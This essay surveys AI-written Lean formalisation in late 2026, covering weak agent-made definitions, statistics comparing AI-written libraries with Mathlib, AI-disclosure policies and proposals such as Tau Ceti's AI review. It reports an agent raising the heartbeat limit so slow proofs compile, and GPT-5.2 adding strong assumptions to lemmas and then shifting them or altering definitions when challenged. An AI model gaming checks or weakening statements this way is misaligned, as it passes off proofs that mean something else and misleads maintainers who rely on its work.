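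The agent had introduced 62 definitions of its own, and the reviewer considered only one of them properly done. One of the other 61 concerns irreducible closed sets, which are closed sets that aren't the union of two smaller ones. The height of such a set is the number of steps in the longest chain of irreducible closed sets below it. In the plane, as algebraic geometers treat it, a point has height 0, a curve has height 1 and the whole plane has height 2. Mathlib already has `Order.height`, which works for any ordered collection, and the agent gave it a second name. In substance, it wrote:

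```lean
noncomputable def IrreducibleCloseds.height
    (Z : IrreducibleCloseds X) : ℕ∞ := Order.height Z
```

The reviewer's correction changes one word:

```lean
noncomputable abbrev IrreducibleCloseds.height
    (Z : IrreducibleCloseds X) : ℕ∞ := Order.height Z
```

The kernel accepts both versions, but they behave differently in later proofs. Mathlib has a lemma that an element has height 0 exactly when nothing lies below it. With `def`, a rewriting tactic can't apply this lemma because the goal contains the agent's new name instead of `Order.height`. Every later proof has to unfold the definition first, as the agent's own proofs did. With `abbrev`, the tactic unfolds the name automatically, so Mathlib's lemmas about height apply directly.

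Other definitions duplicated ones already in Mathlib. One, called `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, is equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and has nothing to do with most of the words in its name. Proving that two such definitions are equal doesn't fully solve the problem. Lean may have attached extra structure to each separately, and replacing one with the other can cause some of Lean's most confusing errors.

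Some definitions were too narrow. The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space, because its proof needed nothing else. Anyone who later needs them for sheaves of rings has to define them again, relate the two definitions, and transfer every useful lemma. Ilin and Nugent say this can be harder than starting from scratch.

The proofs were also slow. Lean limits the work it will do on a piece of code, by default to 200,000 units called heartbeats. When its proofs exceeded the limit, the agent raised the limit, at times to 12.8 million. One of the researchers eventually told the agent to return to the default. The number of unfinished proofs then rose from 3 to 24, and the agent recovered partly by splitting large proofs into named lemmas.

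After the review, Claude and OpenAI's Codex spent two weeks working through a checklist of the reviewer's comments. They did well when a comment asked for a specific change. For example, several lemmas assumed a short exact sequence from one particular construction when any short exact sequence would do, and the agents generalised them easily. They found almost no other such cases on their own. When the reviewer asked for a basic set of lemmas about cohomology, they produced a file of almost 800 lines, mostly lemmas that later proofs happened to need. The definitions did not noticeably improve.

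This was a single project, and the only reviewer was one of the paper's authors. But the explanation is plausible for other projects too. An agent can test whether its next proof compiles, but a good definition helps with proofs that nobody has written yet.

### AI-written libraries compared with Mathlib

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) looked for similar habits across whole libraries. They compared Mathlib with two smaller libraries in which people review every contribution, and with four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line human review. The four include Atlas, which came out of Meta's translation of 26 textbooks, and Tau Ceti, which has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. They also measured a collection of one-off proofs that Mathlib's community reviews but keeps outside the main library.

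| | Mathlib | Two smaller human-reviewed libraries | Mathlib community's one-off proofs | Four AI-written libraries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21 | 0.31–0.64 | 0.89 | 0.81–3.22 |
| Declarations that are instances | 10.7% | 5.4–6.2% | 6.4% | 0.8–3.2% |
| Private declarations | 1.1% | 3.4–4.1% | 3.3% | 14–37% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23% | 24–31% | 19% | 44–54% |

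An inline claim is a fact proved in the middle of a longer proof, where no other proof can use it. Lean uses instances to apply general theorems to a particular structure. Other files can't use private declarations. Users have to supply explicit arguments by hand.

People also write proofs full of inline claims when they only want one theorem. Tau Ceti has exactly as many per theorem as the community's one-off proofs, so on this measure its code looks like the work of a competent person who isn't planning for reuse. But in the other three rows, the AI-written libraries differ even from those one-off proofs, and each difference makes their results harder for other people to use.

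The AI-written libraries also differ from one another. In Atlas, 61% of the text is in declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with 42% in Tau Ceti and 31% in Mathlib. Tau Ceti's rules call for reusable code, which may partly explain why its share is lower than Atlas's. But the comparison doesn't control for subject or age, and Mathlib has had years of reorganisation that the newer libraries haven't. Asher and Pellegrino haven't tested whether their statistics match what reviewers mean by quality.

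### What Mathlib and the AFP ask of authors

Mathlib's rule on disclosing AI use goes back to September 2025. In *policy proposal*, a thread on the community's chat site, Rothgang (2025) argued that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so reviewers need to know what to look for. One participant replied that reviewers should judge the quality of the code and ignore where it came from. Niels Voss warned that people would lie about using AI if reviewers held it against a contribution. Violeta Hernández thought the biggest problem was that an AI makes decisions its user may not notice. Rothgang drafted a policy in December and was still revising it in January 2026.

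The Lean community's contribution guide now allows AI, with conditions. Contributors must say which tools they used and how. They must also understand everything an AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code they submit. Otherwise, according to the guide, a pull request may have "negative value" because the maintainers do the real work. The guide also says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and that meeting them required understanding Lean and writing it by hand. It contains no later assessment.

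This duty to understand the code exists because a reviewer who asks why a definition takes a certain form needs an answer from someone who can also change it. It has a different purpose from the demand that a human understand a proof before believing it, since Lean can establish that the theorem is true.

Counts of AI-assisted pull requests to Mathlib are scarce. *MathlibLemma* (2026) reports a small trial. Researchers chose six of the 1,506 lemmas that an AI pipeline had produced with checked proofs, tidied the names and proofs by hand, and submitted them. Mathlib's maintainers merged three and rejected one as redundant, and the researchers didn't pursue the other two. They held back the other 1,500 lemmas to avoid overloading volunteer reviewers. Six hand-picked lemmas are too few to give an acceptance rate, but the trial shows that Mathlib can accept AI-generated material after human editing.

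*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests to open-source projects in general that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. Contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of cases. The sample excludes good AI contributions, and many projects may not have asked for disclosure, so the figure doesn't show how well Mathlib's rule works. It does suggest that maintainers can't rely on contributors to volunteer the information.

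The submission rules of the Archive of Formal Proofs don't mention AI. Authors don't have to disclose that they used it or show that they understand the proofs. An AI-written development can meet the Archive's other conditions, which include citing the textbooks and articles behind the proofs. It may have more trouble meeting the expectation that an entry's main definitions and theorems are mature enough not to need major changes.

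Without a disclosure rule, outsiders cannot easily tell how many entries AI systems have helped to write. A single clumsy entry usually harms only its author, but many AI-written entries would create work for the editors and for anyone whose change to Isabelle breaks the proofs.

### Large proofs and one small one

AI-written proofs often contain a lot of redundant code. Hales gives the example of sphere packing in 24 dimensions, for which the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written formal proof in March 2026. Later editing cut that proof from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in its compact edition.

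Joseph Myers, a participant on Lean Zulip, had suggested in February how this excess could build up. An AI might write each block of a proof ten times too long, use ten times as many lemmas as it needs, and repeat larger pieces in ten slightly different versions. With *n* such levels, the proof would be 10ⁿ times too long. By this rough measure, the Riemann proof was about 220 times too long, which corresponds to between two and three levels, while the sphere-packing proof was only 2.5 times too long.

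A shorter proof doesn't necessarily have better definitions. Ilin and Nugent's agents were good at reducing the line count when that was the goal, but they left the bad definitions in place.

*Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a July Xena Project post by Kevin Buzzard, describes a larger case. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within a week of Buzzard first asking about a formal proof, the company Logical Intelligence formalised the argument, but only by assuming a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages.

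On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete proof. He had steered the company's model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million. Buzzard called the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent". It contained hard theorems from global class field theory, and formalising that subject had seemed like a fantasy to Buzzard a year earlier. Mathlib's users would like to have those theorems, but somebody would first have to find them in the code and rework them.

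Two weeks later, a mathematician sent Buzzard AI-generated work that was much easier to handle, a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. Sol had found the counterexample, and Anthropic's Claude Fable had formalised it in 1,076 lines. The statement used only Mathlib's own concepts, and Buzzard confirmed it in less than five minutes. At his suggestion, the mathematician submitted the formalisation to Mathlib. A reviewer can realistically read a file of that size.

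### A library without reviewers

One response is to give AI-written mathematics its own library. In *sloplib*, a February thread on Lean Zulip, Buzzard (2026) asked what would go wrong if AI systems wrote and maintained a low-quality extension of Mathlib. He argued that AI can't work on much of modern number theory in Lean because Mathlib still lacks the definitions needed to state the problems. He guessed that fewer than 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every field, and that a sloppy library could supply them in months rather than years.

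Other participants worried about the computing resources needed to compile it all. Chris Birkbeck thought AI-written proofs might discourage people from contributing to Mathlib, since they would get little credit for cleaning up something an AI had "already done". Rémy Degenne wondered how well AI could prove theorems about objects that AI had defined carelessly. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem provided a partial answer in September, since Claude had built the very long proof on many of its own definitions.

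The main disagreement was over who would check the definitions. Buzzard thought people could verify the important ones fairly quickly. Chris Henson, who mostly reviews computer science, said he spends a lot of effort on any definition an AI helped to write. Martin Dvořák suggested allowing only theorems about objects that Mathlib already defines. That would avoid the problem but also rule out the definitions Buzzard wanted.

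Alex Kontorovich passed on an argument from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy that mathematics corrects itself. If an AI defines groups wrongly, it will run into trouble later and have to fix the definition, as human mathematicians do. But when Shreyas Srinivas asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, to formalise a well-known impossibility theorem about distributed computing, it got stuck and added very strong assumptions to important lemmas. When he objected, it moved the assumptions to other lemmas or changed the definitions. Szegedy's argument assumes that a prover in difficulty will repair a definition to match the mathematics, but a prover may instead move the definition further from the mathematics to make the proof easier.

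Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had already designed a library of this kind in late 2025, under the name "merely true", but never launched it. thequantummilkman quotes the plan in full in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. The library would automatically accept any Lean code that compiled without `sorry` or new axioms and was submitted by an identifiable person or organisation. After each new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete any files that no longer compiled and hope that AI agents would restore them.

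The plan would take no time from Mathlib's reviewers, and it would give competing AI groups a shared place to publish. But nobody would check the definitions, so a theorem with a famous name could mean something else. Another weakness is the deletions, which the blogger expects to remove large parts of the library regularly. The blogger would prefer to replace broken proofs with `sorry`.

To prevent arguments over what counts as an improvement, the blogger suggests accepting only changes that lower a score such as

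$$\log T + \log V + \log \sum_i t_i^2 + \log C ,$$

where *T* is the total length of the code, *V* the number of style violations, *tᵢ* the length of each proof, and *C* the work needed to compile everything. The squares reward authors for splitting up long proofs. One proof of 100 tokens adds 10,000 to the sum, while four proofs of 25 tokens add only 2,500. Like any formula of this kind, the score is open to gaming. Once a library has no style violations, log *V* is minus infinity and nothing else matters. The blogger expects to keep adjusting the formula, but no version based on length and speed can detect a definition that means the wrong thing.

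### Tau Ceti and AI review

Tau Ceti began in July 2026, according to Lean FRO's *About*. In the process described in its documentation, people write and review the roadmaps, which set out what to formalise, and write the criteria for review, while AI agents write the code and review each other's contributions.

An agent's pull request to Tau Ceti can add at most 3,000 lines. Once the automatic checks pass, AI reviewers assess it for correctness, generality, reuse, naming and other qualities, and approve it, ask for changes or block it. Their instructions include checking for mistranslated definitions and vacuous statements. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions, and agents repair its code as Mathlib changes, so Mathlib's volunteers don't have to maintain it.

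No human has to read a definition before it enters the library. The project admits that AI-written definitions are "a priori, untrustworthy" and expects to build trust in them by proving more theorems about them and connecting them to other areas. This is close to Szegedy's argument, and it works better in a large library than in a single proof. If a definition of a group were too broad, for instance, some standard theorem about groups would probably fail. But the agents also write the theorems meant to test the definitions, so someone needs to read at least the main statements. The project is developing tools to help people audit long chains of definitions.

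There is little evidence yet on how well AI reviewers perform. Xie and colleagues gave two open models an early version of a Mathlib contribution and the version that maintainers finally accepted. The models scored the accepted version higher 51% and 49% of the time, no better than chance. Both models were small, so Tau Ceti's reviewers may do much better. The project has prototype systems for comparing AI reviews, with people among the judges, and these should eventually provide better evidence.

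By late August, Reservoir's *TauCeti* page listed nine packages that depended on the library. At least three came from Lean's own developers, so the count is weak evidence of outside demand. Tau Ceti won't submit its material to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors are free to take and rework it. This keeps its AI-written code out of Mathlib's review queue until a person decides a piece is worth reworking.

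AINTLIB, a number theory library, relies even more on later cleanup. One Claude agent writes tickets for the others, which tidy code, generalise theorems or break long proofs into smaller ones. Kontorovich had proposed such agents in February to keep a low-quality library from collapsing. The spring experiment with Grothendieck's theorem suggests that such agents will be better at local repairs than at choosing definitions.

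### People who revise the code or choose the definitions

Human revision before merging puts someone with library experience in charge, but it is slow, and a reviser can miss that the proof takes the wrong approach. In the February thread, Buzzard criticised a lemma comparing the sizes of two polynomials. Harmonic's prover Aristotle had written the proof, and a contributor had tried to shorten it to a single 30-line argument without asking whether it was the right argument. Speaking as a Mathlib maintainer, Buzzard said the lemma should follow from the more general fact that if one function grows more slowly than another, it can be the larger of the two only on a bounded set. That fact would be useful for many functions besides polynomials.

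People can avoid this by making the main choices before the AI writes the proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes a group of mathematicians working on Banach lattices, which are normed vector spaces with a compatible order. One of them, David Muñoz-Lahoz, set out to build a reusable library for the field with AI writing the code. He had the core theory in place within two months, then taught others how to contribute. Taylor uses the term "semi-autoformalisation" for this approach, in which a person guides the definitions and statements and an AI does the rest.

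This arrangement seems the best available for material that people will build on. It uses expert time on work that the kernel can't help with and that AI systems have been weakest at. But it requires every field to have someone like Muñoz-Lahoz, who knows both the mathematics and Lean and is willing to look after the result. A separate repository is enough for a one-off check that a theorem is true.

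Taylor writes that AI-generated Lean code was of "extremely poor quality" in February and had improved dramatically by November. This is a user's impression rather than a Mathlib reviewer's verdict, but the shortened Riemann proof also suggests that late-2026 models can remove most of the excess length when people direct them and pay for the computing. In the November measurements, the AI-written libraries were still well outside the human range on instances, private declarations and explicit arguments. How much the definitions have improved is less clear, because Ilin and Nugent's count of one good definition in 62 comes from the spring. Someone could test this by giving a current model the same theorem and textbook proof and asking the same expert how many of its definitions belong in Mathlib.
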